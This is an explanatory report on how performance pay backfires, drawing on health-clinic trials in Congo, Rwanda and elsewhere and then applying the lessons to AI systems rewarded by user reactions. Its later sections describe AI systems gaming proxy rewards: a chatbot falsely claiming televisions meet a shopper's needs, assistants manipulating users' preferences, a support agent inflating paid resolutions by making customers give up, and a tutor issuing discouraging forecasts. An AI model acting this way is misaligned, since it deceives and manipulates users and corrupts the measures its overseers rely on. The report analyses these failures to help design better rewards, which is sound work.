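cost to the provider = (h² + p²) ÷ 2

Zero stands for the situation without a reward, so all the results are changes from it. The squares in the cost mean that each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before.

The payer now offers *b* for each unit of the measure. The provider adds effort until the next bit costs as much as it earns. For helpful effort, the next bit costs *h* and earns *b*. For pleasing effort, it costs *p* and earns *b* × *m*. The provider therefore chooses h = b and p = b × m, which gives

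measure = b × (1 + m²)

target = b × (1 − m × d)

The measure always rises, but the target falls when m × d is greater than 1, where m is how strongly recipients respond to pleasing effort and d is how much it harms them. The table shows two examples with a reward of 1.

| | Helpful effort | Pleasing effort | Change in measure | Change in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1.5, d = 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 | +3.25 | +0.4 |
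| m = 2, d = 0.8 | 1 | 2 | +5 | −0.6 |

The measure rises more in the harmful case, so a payer who used it to choose between the two schemes would pick the harmful one. Checking whether the provider gives more real help would not reveal the problem either, because helpful effort rises by the same amount in both. In the harmful case, no positive reward does any good, and the damage grows in proportion to the reward.

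If recipients simply maximised their own utility, they would not respond favourably to something that harmed them. For any harmful action, *m* would then be zero or negative, so *m* × *d* could never exceed 1. The model also covers cases where people like what is good for them. If a clinic attracts patients by opening on market day, *d* is negative, and the reward raises the target by more than the helpful effort alone would.

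The model assumes that pleasing recipients does not make helping them any harder. Often both draw on the same time and attention, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of teaching to the test. Adding c × h × p to the cost allows for this, where *c* is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the two tasks compete more. Helpful effort becomes

h = b × (1 − c × m) ÷ (1 − c²)

When *m* is 2 and *c* is 0.6, a reward of 1 reduces helpful effort by about 0.31. The target then falls even if pleasing effort is harmless in itself, because it replaces helpful effort.

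### Baker's distorted measures

The economist George Baker analysed this kind of problem in papers published in 1992 and 2002. In his sense, a measure is distorted when the actions that raise it most are not the ones that do most for the target. Distortion depends on how the provider's actions change the measure and the target, which can differ from how the two usually move together. For example, pupils with high practice scores probably also do well in exams, because some pupils are better at mathematics. But a school can learn little from that correlation about whether a chatbot that raises practice scores by supplying answers also improves exam results.

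In the 2002 paper, Baker pictured the effects of the provider's actions on the measure and on the target as two arrows, one for each. If the arrows point the same way, rewarding the measure is as good as rewarding the target. When the angle between them passes 90 degrees, the reward starts to damage the target. The angles in the two examples above are about 78 and 102 degrees.

The same reasoning shows how strong the reward should be when the target still rises. Suppose the payer values each unit of the target at 1 and has to cover the provider's cost of effort. The best reward is then

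b = (1 − m × d) ÷ (1 + m²)

If effort spent pleasing people had no effect on the measure, the best reward would be 1, and the payer would gain 0.5 after costs. With *m* at 1.5 and *d* at 0.4, the best reward is about 0.12 and the gain about 0.025, a twentieth as much. So a payer can lose nearly all the benefit of performance pay well before the scheme backfires. With so little left to gain, a flat wage would be simpler and almost as good.

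A better measure can remove some of the distortion. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* (Roland and Dudley, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which medical students treated hypothetical patients. When the students were paid per service, they provided too many services. Rewarding them for providing the number that was best for the patient reduced the excess. The researchers had decided what that number was, which a health ministry can rarely do for each real patient.

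### Providers that misjudge recipients

In the model so far, the measure can't fall, because the provider knows how people will respond. The Congolese clinics apparently did not. Suppose a provider believes that each unit of pleasing effort will raise the measure by *n*, when it actually changes it by *m*. The provider chooses p = b × n, and the result is

measure = b × (1 + m × n)

The measure falls when m × n is below −1. If a clinic expects a response of 2 but gets −0.8, a reward of 1 lowers the measure by 0.6 instead of raising it by the expected 5.

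In Haut-Katanga, helpful effort might stand for better attendance, and pleasing effort for low fees and extra promotion. Staff expected the low fees and promotion to bring in patients, but something about them or their consequences kept patients away. The numbers illustrate how this could happen and are not estimates. Nobody measured *m* or *n* there, and the model does not show whether villagers distrusted low prices or disliked clinics that had run short of equipment.

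For the measure to fall, the strategy must actually lower it, because with *m* at zero the helpful effort would still raise the measure. The provider must also keep making the mistake. A clinic that discovered that *m* was −0.8 would reverse its strategy, and its measure would rise by 1.64. Learning this from monthly figures is difficult when illness, harvests and rain also change the number of visits. A system that compares many alternatives can learn it more easily, so training on a score tends to correct this error but not the Goodhart problem.

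The English services may have made a similar mistake by overestimating how many clients they could move towards abstinence. But the extra assessment, the reorganisation and the stress on staff could also have reduced completions, even if the services judged their clients correctly.

Explaining the Ugandan result requires a different addition to the model. Suppose an unpaid worker gets goodwill worth *g* from each visit, while a seller gets a profit of *b* but suffers embarrassment worth *s*. The unpaid worker chooses effort *g*, and the seller chooses *b* − *s*. Selling therefore reduces effort if the profit *b* is smaller than *g* + *s*.

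This implies that a small reward can do worse than either a large one or none. Miller and Babiarz describe an experiment with that result, in which students collecting donations for charity worked less hard for a small payment than for nothing. They also describe a theory by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole that could explain it. In this theory, payment changes what people infer about someone from an action, so a volunteer who accepts money may look less generous. If that was the problem in Uganda, a larger profit per visit might have solved it. In the other two patterns, as modelled here, a larger reward makes the problem worse.

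### Gains in Rwanda and in a later Congolese programme

Performance pay has worked in some places, including in Rwanda, whose scheme also paid clinics by volume. A 2011 study by Paulin Basinga and colleagues found that the scheme increased deliveries in health facilities by 23 percent. Miller and Babiarz report that preventive visits by young children rose by 25 to 50 percent, and that the gap between what staff knew and what they did shrank by a fifth. (They also put the rise in deliveries at more than 20 percentage points, which is a much larger change unless nearly all women already gave birth in a facility. The percentage is the safer figure.)

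Health seems to have improved as well. Infants' weight for their age rose by about half a standard deviation, and the height of children aged two to four rose by a quarter of a standard deviation, though the scheme did not pay for either. In Haut-Katanga, children in the areas with performance pay were, if anything, slightly lighter than children in the areas without it.

The most direct contrast with Haut-Katanga comes from the same country. *The Governance of Non-Profits and Their Social Impact* (Fangwa, Flammer and colleagues, 2023) studied a programme that started in 2017 in 11 Congolese provinces, including Haut-Katanga. A random draw assigned 674 health centres to performance pay and 325 to a comparison group. Each quarter, the comparison centres received the average amount earned by the performance-pay centres in their district. Centres in both groups therefore got about the same amount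 from the payer, as in the earlier experiment.

The centres with performance pay earned money for 22 services and a bonus for quality. Auditors visited each centre every quarter to check the numbers, score its quality, give advice and help the staff write an improvement plan. Local associations asked people at home whether they had received the treatment and how satisfied they were.

The groups did not clearly differ in the first five quarters. In the next five, the centres with performance pay provided 23 percent more services than the comparison centres, and about a quarter more per employee. Stillbirths fell by 0.21 percentage points and deaths in the first four weeks of life by 0.11 points. Together, these had made up 0.91 percent of births before the programme, so the combined rate fell by about a third.

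Some of the apparent increase in services may be due to better record-keeping, since the figures come from administrative records and clinics' registers had proved unreliable in Haut-Katanga.

A change in who gave birth at the centres could also explain some of the fall in deaths. Births at the centres with performance pay rose by 14 percent, and the additional mothers may have had easier pregnancies. But even if none of those extra babies had died, the death rate would have fallen only from 0.91 to 0.80 percent, about a third of the reported improvement. Fangwa and colleagues also checked whether the centres were sending risky cases elsewhere, and found no clear rise in deaths at other facilities in the same districts.

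The trial shows that a package including performance pay can succeed in conditions similar to those where performance pay alone had failed. It does not show that the reward caused the gains, because the same centres also had the audits and the advice. The later programme's extra time is unlikely to explain the difference, because the Haut-Katanga scheme ran for more than two years, and the later programme was already showing results by that point.

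### The same money without conditions

Most performance-pay programmes also give clinics extra money and more freedom to spend it, and either could cause a rise in visits. De Walque, Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, separated these effects from that of the incentive by combining trials from Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Some clinics in each country received performance pay, and others received funds that did not depend on results.

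Both groups did better than clinics that carried on as usual. The only clear additional gain from performance pay was in deliveries at health facilities. For prenatal and postnatal visits, measles vaccination and contraception, clinics did about as well without performance pay, even where they received much less money. In one trial, according to the full version of *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, the programme provided $3.49 per person a year with performance pay and $1.74 without it.

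Rewarding staff can improve care only so far, because much of what is wrong with a clinic is outside their control. In the five African countries where de Walque and colleagues examined prenatal visits, staff carried out about 50 to 60 percent of the steps the World Health Organization considers essential. Missing equipment or knowledge explained most of the shortfall. Up to a third of it came from steps that staff left out even though they had everything they needed. If a reward had fixed all of those omissions, staff would have carried out at most another 13 to 17 percent of the essential steps.

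The rewards fixed little of it. Performance-based financing in Cameroon and Nigeria improved equipment and supplies, but did not generally get staff to use what they had. In the few steps that clearly changed, staff left out more of what they could have done. The World Bank's *Focus on quality key to effective healthcare reform in developing nations* (2022) summarises the wider record as more patients treated but often no better care.

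The report also raises the possibility that performance pay works mostly by showing staff which services are important, rather than through the money itself, as evidence from Argentina and Nigeria suggests. If so, a payer might get the same result more cheaply by telling staff directly, because checking clinics' claims can take up to a third of a programme's administrative costs.

### What the successful schemes did differently

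The government in Haut-Katanga spent much less per resident than similar schemes did elsewhere. Both groups had the same budget, so its size alone cannot explain why one did worse. But the low spending left the clinics dependent on patients' fees, so a mistaken fee cut was costly.

The Haut-Katanga clinics also competed for shares of a fixed budget. Roland and Dudley report that paying providers for each success usually motivates them better than making each provider's reward depend on how the others do.

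The programmes also differed in whether they paid for quality. In Haut-Katanga, a careless consultation earned as much as a good one. In Rwanda, a clinic's quality score affected what it earned for its services. The later Congolese programme paid a quality bonus of up to 25 percent, based on a list of good practices worth 400 points. A centre that had earned $1,000 for services received no bonus with a quality score below 50 percent, $150 with a score of 60 percent, and the full $250 with a score above 80 percent.

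That formula gives some centres much stronger reasons to improve than others. Moving from 49 to 50 percent is worth $125, while moving from 60 to 61 is worth $2.50. A centre at 30 percent may see little point in trying. The score also mostly measures things an auditor can check, and Fangwa and colleagues found the biggest increases in planning, financial management and general organisation. Scores for maternity and prenatal care rose too, by about 40 points out of 100. The auditors did not score the comparison centres, so some of these increases might have happened anyway.

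### Where people already wanted the service

Results also depend on whether people already want the service. In Rwanda, rewards worked best for deliveries among women already in contact with community health workers. Clinics partnered with midwives, who found pregnant women and referred them. The rewards did not overcome women's reluctance to start prenatal visits early.

The combined trials show the same contrast, with extra gains for deliveries but none for prenatal visits. Haut-Katanga does too, since prenatal care fell there but deliveries did not clearly change. A woman in labour needs help that day, while the benefit of a check-up in the fourth month is harder to see. Staff can more easily influence where a woman goes for care than convince her that she needs it.

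Prices could explain part of this pattern. De Walque and colleagues give an example from Nigeria in which a clinic earned $12 for a delivery and $1.20 for a prenatal visit. The gap was even wider in Rwanda. In both countries, staff who respond to money would concentrate on deliveries, whatever the women thought. In Haut-Katanga, a delivery earned only about four times as much as a prenatal visit.

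Performance pay can also increase the use of prenatal care. When Cambodia's government paid private organisations by results to run health services in some districts, the share of women who used prenatal care rose by 32 percentage points, according to Miller and Babiarz. The share also rose in Indonesia under a scheme that rewarded whole villages with larger grants. Women's visits there benefited their own community, which may have made the reward seem less like a clinic's private interest.

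A payer can also reward the recipients. Conditional cash transfers give families money for doing certain things, such as attending check-ups. De Walque and colleagues describe a review that compared these transfers with vouchers for patients and with performance-based financing. All three had similar effects on most services, but cash transfers raised prenatal visits more than the other two did. In Nicaragua, clinics earned a bonus for reaching families who were already in a cash transfer programme, so the money the mothers received may partly explain the clinics' success.

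### Advice and other rewards

Staff in Haut-Katanga had no advice on how to attract patients, whereas the later programme gave its centres advice every quarter. In the model, good feedback makes the provider's belief about recipients more accurate. The later programme's feedback dealt mostly with medical practice and organisation, though staff could also learn from the satisfaction interviews. In 20 interviews conducted by Fangwa and colleagues, participants said that lack of training and know-how was a major obstacle and that the feedback was essential.

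Advice may produce much of the improvement even without a reward. In Kyrgyzstan, a programme trained staff in the care of mothers and newborns, and quality improved even in the group that received only training and supervision. To find out what a reward adds, a payer could give all clinics the same audits and advice, and offer performance pay to half of them.

Rewards do not have to be money. Bernal and Martinez, in *In-Kind Incentives and Health Worker Performance*, tested in-kind rewards for health workers in El Salvador. Miller and Babiarz describe a trial in Zambia in which public recognition worked better than payment for hairdressers selling condoms to their customers. The effect was strongest among hairdressers who seemed to care most about preventing HIV. Customers may see a trophy in the salon as a sign that the hairdresser wants to help, which a commission would not suggest.

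These differences between schemes suggest what makes performance pay work, but they do not prove it, because the successful programmes tended to have several advantages at once and operated in different health systems. Kovacs, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *How are pay-for-performance schemes in healthcare designed in low- and middle-income countries?*, note that designs and effects vary widely and that systematic evidence on the designs was lacking.

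### How often performance pay backfires

The six cases in the table are all failures, so they don't show how common failure is. Reviews of health care suggest that the rewarded measure rarely falls. In 2015, Roland and Dudley knew of no study in which performance pay had caused a statistically significant drop in a measure it targeted. They covered doctors and hospitals, and wrote before the Congolese experiment appeared in a journal.

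Later evidence contradicts the claim that performance pay never works. *Paying for performance to improve the delivery of health interventions* (Diaconu, Falconer and colleagues, 2021) reviews research from low- and middle-income countries for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care. According to Evidence4Health's summary (2021), the review covered 59 studies and found that performance pay may have both positive and negative effects on the services it targets.

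Narrower reviews give a similar picture of modest benefits and uneven results:

- Patel (2018), in *Structural, institutional and organizational factors associated with successful pay for performance programmes*, found that most of 13 studies reported better quality of care for mothers and children.
- Blacklock, MacPepple and colleagues (2016), in *Paying for Performance to Improve the Delivery and Uptake of Family Planning*, also found 13 studies, with mixed results.
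- The review that de Walque and colleagues describe found average gains of roughly 2 to 7 percentage points across cash transfers, vouchers and performance-based financing. For performance-based financing, the gains were clear for family planning, deliveries and vaccinations, but not for prenatal or postnatal visits.

If the effects of performance pay schemes vary widely around an average gain of 3 points, a good number of the schemes will do harm. Many of those declines will be too small for a single study to distinguish from chance, and a review that counts only significant results will list them as no effect.

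Roland and Dudley's 2015 finding of no significant declines is also a little suspicious. If performance pay made no difference to any of 100 measures, two or three would still show a significant fall by chance at the usual 5 percent standard. The true effects may be mostly positive, but researchers may also be slower to publish or emphasise a decline.

Extra money can also hide a backfire. If the extra money raises the use of clinics by six points and the reward for volume lowers it by two, a comparison with ordinary clinics will show a gain of four. Only a comparison with clinics that get the same funding without the reward can reveal the loss, and such trials are much rarer. The Haut-Katanga experiment made this comparison, which may partly explain why it found a fall that other evaluations would have missed.

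These reviews are a poor guide to the Goodhart pattern because they mostly count the services that the schemes reward. A review that counts visits will show a success even if the visits do no good. Cambodia's scheme increased several rewarded services, including vaccinations and vitamin supplements, but infant deaths and childhood diarrhoea did not fall. This was disappointing but not a backfire, and the payer learned of it only because someone had measured health separately.

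## Choosing rewards for AI systems that serve people

The clinics in Haut-Katanga kept their fees low even though fewer patients came. An AI system trained on millions of users' reactions is unlikely to persist in a mistake like that, because training makes low-scoring behaviour rarer. After enough rounds, the system's behaviour reflects how people respond, so the measure rises more reliably than it did in Congo. If what pleases people also harms them, the harm increases too.

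This is an inference from how training works, and no study in the six cases tested it. It could fail for rare users, who contribute few reactions. If one user in 10,000 has an eating disorder and the system cannot recognise them, it will treat them like everyone else who asks about diets, and their distress will barely change the average score.

It could also fail when effects are slow. Suppose more frequent notifications immediately raise use of an app by 5 percent but cause an extra 1 percent of users to leave each month. A two-week test will show a gain, but after five months people will use the app less than they would have without the change. A company that trains its system only on the two-week figures can repeat the Congolese mistake over a longer period.

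### Choices cannot separate wants from mistakes

A developer might hope that a system with enough data could work out what users really want and correct for their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot provide this. They describe a person by their preferences and by a "planner", which is whatever turns those preferences into actions, including habits and biases:

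behaviour = planner(preferences)

Suppose Maya watches videos until two every morning. At least four explanations fit:

- She wants to watch until two and acts on it.
- She wants to be asleep by midnight but has weak self-control.
- She has no preference and watches out of habit.
- She hates videos and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.

Observing Maya for more nights will not help, because the proof already assumes the observer can predict everything she will do. Any preferences can fit her behaviour if we assume a strange enough way of turning those preferences into actions.

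Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the preferences and the planner. By this measure, the explanation that Maya always does what she wants is among the simplest, since a program can copy her preferences straight from her behaviour. The explanation that she always does the opposite of what she wants is about as short, because it only reverses both the preferences and the planner. A realistic account of her biases is probably longer than these absurd ones, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. This last claim is a conjecture, and the results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

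People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as an error. A developer has to supply such assumptions too, for example that what Maya decides at breakfast counts for more than what she does at two in the morning. Asking her is useful, but her answer is also behaviour, so the developer still has to assume that she is honest and knows herself. The result means that a company cannot avoid choosing assumptions by collecting more clicks, but it does not make reasonable assumptions unreliable.

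### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

Even a developer who knew what people valued could probably measure only part of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a content feed with four valuable attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's overall value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares can be at most 100.

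The company rewards only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The table shows an invented path for such a feed, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded sum | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

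At first the reward does some good, because the feed had neglected revenue and engagement quality. After the midpoint, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system settles at the highest possible score, every attribute missing from the measure ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could raise the score by reducing it further.

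They also give a condition under which the loss can grow without limit. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this requires the omitted attributes to be able to fall far enough. If the feed in the table had started at 3 for everything, its overall value would have been 12, and even full optimisation would have improved it. Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and letting it fall to that minimum would make things worse than today, however much everything else improved. The feed in the table meets this condition, because with no diversity its value could be at most 17.3, below the 18 it started with.

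The comparison suggests that a strong reward is riskier for a service that already does a lot of unmeasured good than for a poor one. But the theorems describe only where optimisation ends, so a company cannot use them to predict how soon the decline will begin.

### When the system can change what people want

This report has so far assumed that what people value stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their framework, each action by the system can change the user's preferences, beliefs or emotions as well as the user's situation. The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times, and the developer has to decide which score to use.

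In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Suppose the assistant serves her for ten weeks and that, if left alone, she will change her mind after five. Until then, a healthy week is worth 1 to her and a fast-food week −1. Afterwards the values are reversed. The assistant could also play down her health worries in the first week, which would change her mind from the second week on.

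| What the assistant does | Judged by Alice's initial preferences | By her current preferences each week | By her final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses fast food throughout | **10** | 0 | −10 |
| Orders what she asks for each week | 0 | **10** | 0 |
| Plays down her worries, orders fast food throughout | −10 | 8 | **10** |

Each standard picks a different action. Judging by Alice's current preferences is a fragile compromise, though it looks sensible. If she enjoyed her fast food at 1.3 a week instead of 1 once she had stopped worrying, playing down her worries would score 10.7 and win on that standard too.

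Carroll and colleagues make the same point with the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them. His first exposure scores -100 points and every later one scores 100. A system rewarded for the total of Bob's reactions, each scored as it happens, will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it has more than two rounds. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to collect clicks over time have roughly this goal.

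Holding on to initial preferences has the opposite problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob already believed conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy content even if he later had doubts. They compare eight possible standards and find that each either encourages influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

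The formulas cannot show which kinds of influence are acceptable. Bob's numbers would also fit someone who dreads the first run with a coach and then comes to love running. Most people would welcome that change but object to Bob's, so a developer has to judge the kind of influence as well as the score.

### A support agent paid per resolved conversation

These problems also affect ordinary purchases of AI. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) reports that several prominent AI providers are promoting payment by outcome. Amazon's 2026 guidance gives the example of an AI recruiter that earns one sum for each successful candidate screened and another for each successful hire. Existing ways of charging also have faults, since payment by the amount of text can reward long-winded answers and a flat subscription can reward answers that cost the provider little to produce.

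For customer support, the obvious outcome to pay for is a resolved conversation, but the shop and the vendor have to define "resolved" in the contract. Satisfied customers often leave without saying anything, so a vendor paid only when customers say thanks would earn too little. Suppose the shop therefore counts silence as a resolution and pays $1 for every conversation that the software does not pass on to staff. The table shows two ways the software could treat 1,000 customers.

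| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved by the software | 600 | 550 |
| Customer passed on to staff | 250 | 100 |
| Customer gives up | 150 | 350 |
| Conversations paid for | 750 | 900 |

The vendor earns $150 more from policy B, although B solves fewer problems and more than doubles the number of people who give up. The shop's reports will show a resolution rate of 90 percent instead of 75. If staff solve nine in ten of the problems they receive, 825 customers in total get help under A and 640 under B.

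Here, customers respond by giving up, and this can happen without anyone planning it. The vendor might test a version of the software that asks for the order number twice or takes longer to offer a human, see paid resolutions rise, and keep it. The pressure comes from choosing versions this way, and probably not from the software knowing about the fee. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested two language models in 240 runs and found that describing an incentive in the prompt had no detectable effect on success.

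The shop could contact a random sample of the customers whose conversations it paid for a few days later and ask whether their problem was solved. On average, 80 percent would say yes under A and 61 percent under B. If the shop multiplies the number of paid conversations by that share, it pays $600 for A and $550 for B, and the vendor no longer gains by choosing B.

The vendor still earns nothing for passing a customer on, so it would earn more from a version that solved 605 problems and let the other 395 people give up than from A. The shop could fix this by also charging the vendor $1 for each customer who gives up. The vendor would then earn $450 from A, $200 from B and $210 from the third version.

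The charge also has a statistical advantage. With 100 replies for each policy, chance alone would put B ahead of A about one time in six without the charge and about one time in a hundred with it.

The follow-up survey can fail if people who gave up are less likely to answer it. Suppose 40 percent of customers whose problem was solved reply, but only 20 percent of those who gave up. The apparent success rates would be 89 percent for A and 76 percent for B. Without the charge, the shop would pay $667 for A and $683 for B, so B would be ahead again. The shop can reduce this problem by checking its own records for repeat contacts, returned goods and cancelled accounts, which don't depend on survey replies.

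Checking costs money, so it makes sense to check where the evidence already available is weakest. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment on paying an AI service to use a better model for a task. The best contract inspected only short answers, since length was a free but rough sign of quality, and it left the buyer 14 percent better off than the best contract without inspections. The shop could likewise skip customers who wrote that the problem was solved and survey the silent ones. But it should not publish a rule that the software can easily satisfy. If a "thank you" prevented an inspection, the vendor would have a reason to coax customers into saying it.

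### Feedback after the consequences

In the support example, the customer's answer improves because time has passed. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built this idea into training in *RLHS*, where small chatbots learned to advise simulated shoppers. A larger language model played both the shopper and the judge. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them before buying one or none.

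The real benefit was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper needed. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product was $1,000 got a benefit of 0.8.

When the judge rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had the very high resolution he needed, when none did. Satisfaction and benefit both rose when the judge saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results, and Liang and colleagues report that their method also improved both measures in a study with real people.

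A chatbot can raise its immediate ratings by inflating customers' expectations. The method avoids this because the simulated outcome comes from a model that does not see the sales talk, so exaggeration cannot make the outcome look better. The simulator may still be wrong about televisions, but the method gives the chatbot no incentive to make those errors worse.

Simulating later feedback takes less time than waiting for it, but shopping is unusually easy to simulate because a television's resolution is a definite fact and the customer's need stays the same. It is much harder to simulate how a friendship will look six months after a quarrel. Waiting for real feedback avoids this difficulty, but people who have stopped using the service are hard to reach.

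Judging a service in hindsight is most clearly unreliable when the service has changed the person judging it. The Claude users who rated conversations highly after adopting false beliefs are one example, and Alice, who would end up content with her fast food, is another.

Rewarding an AI system for accurately forecasting how each user will fare can go wrong when people react to the forecast, as Chan (2022) shows in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. Suppose an AI tutor forecasts whether a pupil will pass an exam. The pupil has a 30 percent chance of passing, and hearing a forecast moves that chance 40 percent of the way towards it. Under a standard rule for rewarding accuracy, the tutor scores best by telling the pupil they have no chance, because this lowers their real chance to 18 percent and makes the result easier to predict.

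A penalty for false forecasts reduces this problem. In Chan's formula, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the pupil's original chance would raise the best forecast to about 23 percent. But the auditor would have to know the original chance, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. The simulator in Liang and colleagues' method avoids the problem because its predictions go to the judge, not to the person they describe.

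### Independent outcomes and comparison groups

Another way to stop a system from raising its own grade is to measure results where it cannot help. In the Turkish schools, the exam without AI revealed a loss that had not shown up on the practice sheets. A shop can look for repeat complaints, and a health service can test patients' blood instead of asking how they feel about their app. The evidence for this remedy is good in education, where exams exist anyway. Elsewhere, measuring outcomes independently can cost far more than collecting ratings, and it isn't clear how to test for loneliness or good judgement.

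Test results can mislead when people leave before the test. If the weakest students stop coming to a course, the average exam score rises even though nobody has learned more. The English drug services had a similar problem because their abstinence figures covered only clients who stayed long enough for a review. The payer has to count everyone who started, including those who left.

An outcome alone still does not show what caused it. Neth notes that outcomes may worsen for reasons unrelated to the reward, or that a helpful system may be counteracting a decline. Randomly assigning people to comparison groups deals with this, because outside events affect all the groups alike. Online companies already run randomised tests, like the one the GPT-4o update passed, so the main extra work is following users for longer.

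Detecting a change in a rare harm requires very large groups. Suppose a serious problem occurs in one conversation in 1,300, and a new version makes it 10 percent more common. By a standard calculation, the developer would need about two million conversations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. A school's tutoring program has too few conversations for such a test, though a popular chatbot has enough.

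Comparison groups also fail when users affect each other. A pupil without the chatbot may copy from a friend who has it, which makes the two groups look more alike than they would in separate schools. Assigning whole schools or regions at random reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare.

### Limits on optimisation

If optimising a measure helps at first and does harm later, a developer can stop early. In the feed example, stopping halfway would have given the best possible result. However, the halfway point is hard to recognise without measuring the attributes that the measure leaves out. Neth suggests optimising until things seem to get worse overall, then stopping and looking for a better measure. The developer then needs to judge only whether things are getting better or worse, but slow harm may appear long after the training that caused it.

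Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two further limits. The first requires the system to hold the unmeasured attributes constant while it improves the measured ones. The second requires frequent updates to the measure, so that it always covers what people currently care about most. Combining the two leads to the best possible state in their model. Neth objects that both require information that designers lack, which is why they used a partial measure in the first place.

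The evidence for limits is mostly theoretical, though Neth cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which training against a simplified reward model showed the same rise and decline. Limits also require the developer to give up some improvement. They don't fix a reward that encourages the wrong behavior from the start, since weakening such a reward only reduces the harm.

A developer can also limit how far ahead the system plans. A feed optimized only for the next click gains little from spending a month changing somebody's tastes. Carroll and colleagues consider this a useful but imperfect control, because a shorter horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Of the ways people might respond to the system, quick habit formation is the most likely to defeat this control. If people get hooked within one session, hooking them still increases the reward of a system that plans only an hour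 ahead.

### Combined and held-back measures

Rewarding several measures at once can make gaming less attractive. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Studying improves both scores, while cheating on the test or looking up the homework answers improves only one.

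Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each of a student's two scores, and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3 points to one score. If only the test counts, cheating on it adds 3 points to the grade and study adds 2. If both scores count equally, study still adds 2 points but cheating adds only 1.5. But if cheating added 5 points to a score, no weighting would make study the better choice, because a student could split the hour between the two kinds of cheating and gain 2.5 points on both scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a grading rule can encourage the wanted effort if and only if nobody can get better measured results by putting that effort elsewhere.

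For the support agent, fast replies might correspond to the test and solved problems to the homework. The approach fails if one customer reaction raises every measure. A flattered user may give a better rating, return more often and say the conversation was more helpful, so combining those three measures would not reduce the reward for flattery.

A developer can also keep some measures out of training and use them only as a check. If satisfaction rises during training and an unused measure of regret rises too, something is probably wrong. The drawback is that the system cannot learn from the unused measures. Secrecy alone is weak protection. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can learn hidden rules by watching the decisions, and that hidden rules also give insiders an advantage.

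The protection also weakens each time the test is reused. If a developer makes 20 harmful versions, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the held-back test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. A developer who keeps trying until a version passes is in effect training on the test, so developers need fresh checks and a record of how many versions failed.

Users can make a held-back measure misleading without knowing that it exists. If a chatbot convinces them that its bad advice was good, they will report few regrets on any survey. At least one held-back measure should therefore rely on something other than users' opinions, such as exam results, a bank balance or the account of the other person in a quarrel.

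### Is it paternalism?

An adult who likes a flattering assistant or a feed of angry posts may reasonably ask why a company should decide that these are bad for them. Overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalism. A company also has reasons to abuse that power, and it can do so by calling any inconvenient preference a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes this worry more serious, because no one can prove the company wrong from people's behaviour alone.

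The strongest reply is that a company cannot avoid favoring some of a user's choices over others. Someone who clicks on an infuriating post may also say that they want fewer of them, and Maya wants different things at breakfast than at two in the morning. Rewarding clicks favors what people click on over what they say they want, and it looks neutral only because clicks are easy to count.

Most of the remedies also leave people free to choose. Customers report what happened to them in the follow-up survey, and hindsight feedback lets them judge with better information. A company can let people make a choice without rewarding its software for getting them to make it. Alice's assistant could order the fast food when she asks, but get no reward for talking her into wanting it. That seems a fair default for competent adults, since the assistant respects her current request and has no reward for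 manipulating her later ones.

The reply is less convincing when a service refuses a direct request. The mathematics tutor with safeguards refused to give answers, and a school can justify this because teaching pupils is its job and it already decides what they practise. A general chat assistant has no such authority over an adult who just wants the solution. If Alice asked for refusals in advance, her assistant has some authority, but it comes from an earlier decision that she now rejects. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about such cases, because people manage to help friends who change their minds, even though they have no general theory of which wishes should count.
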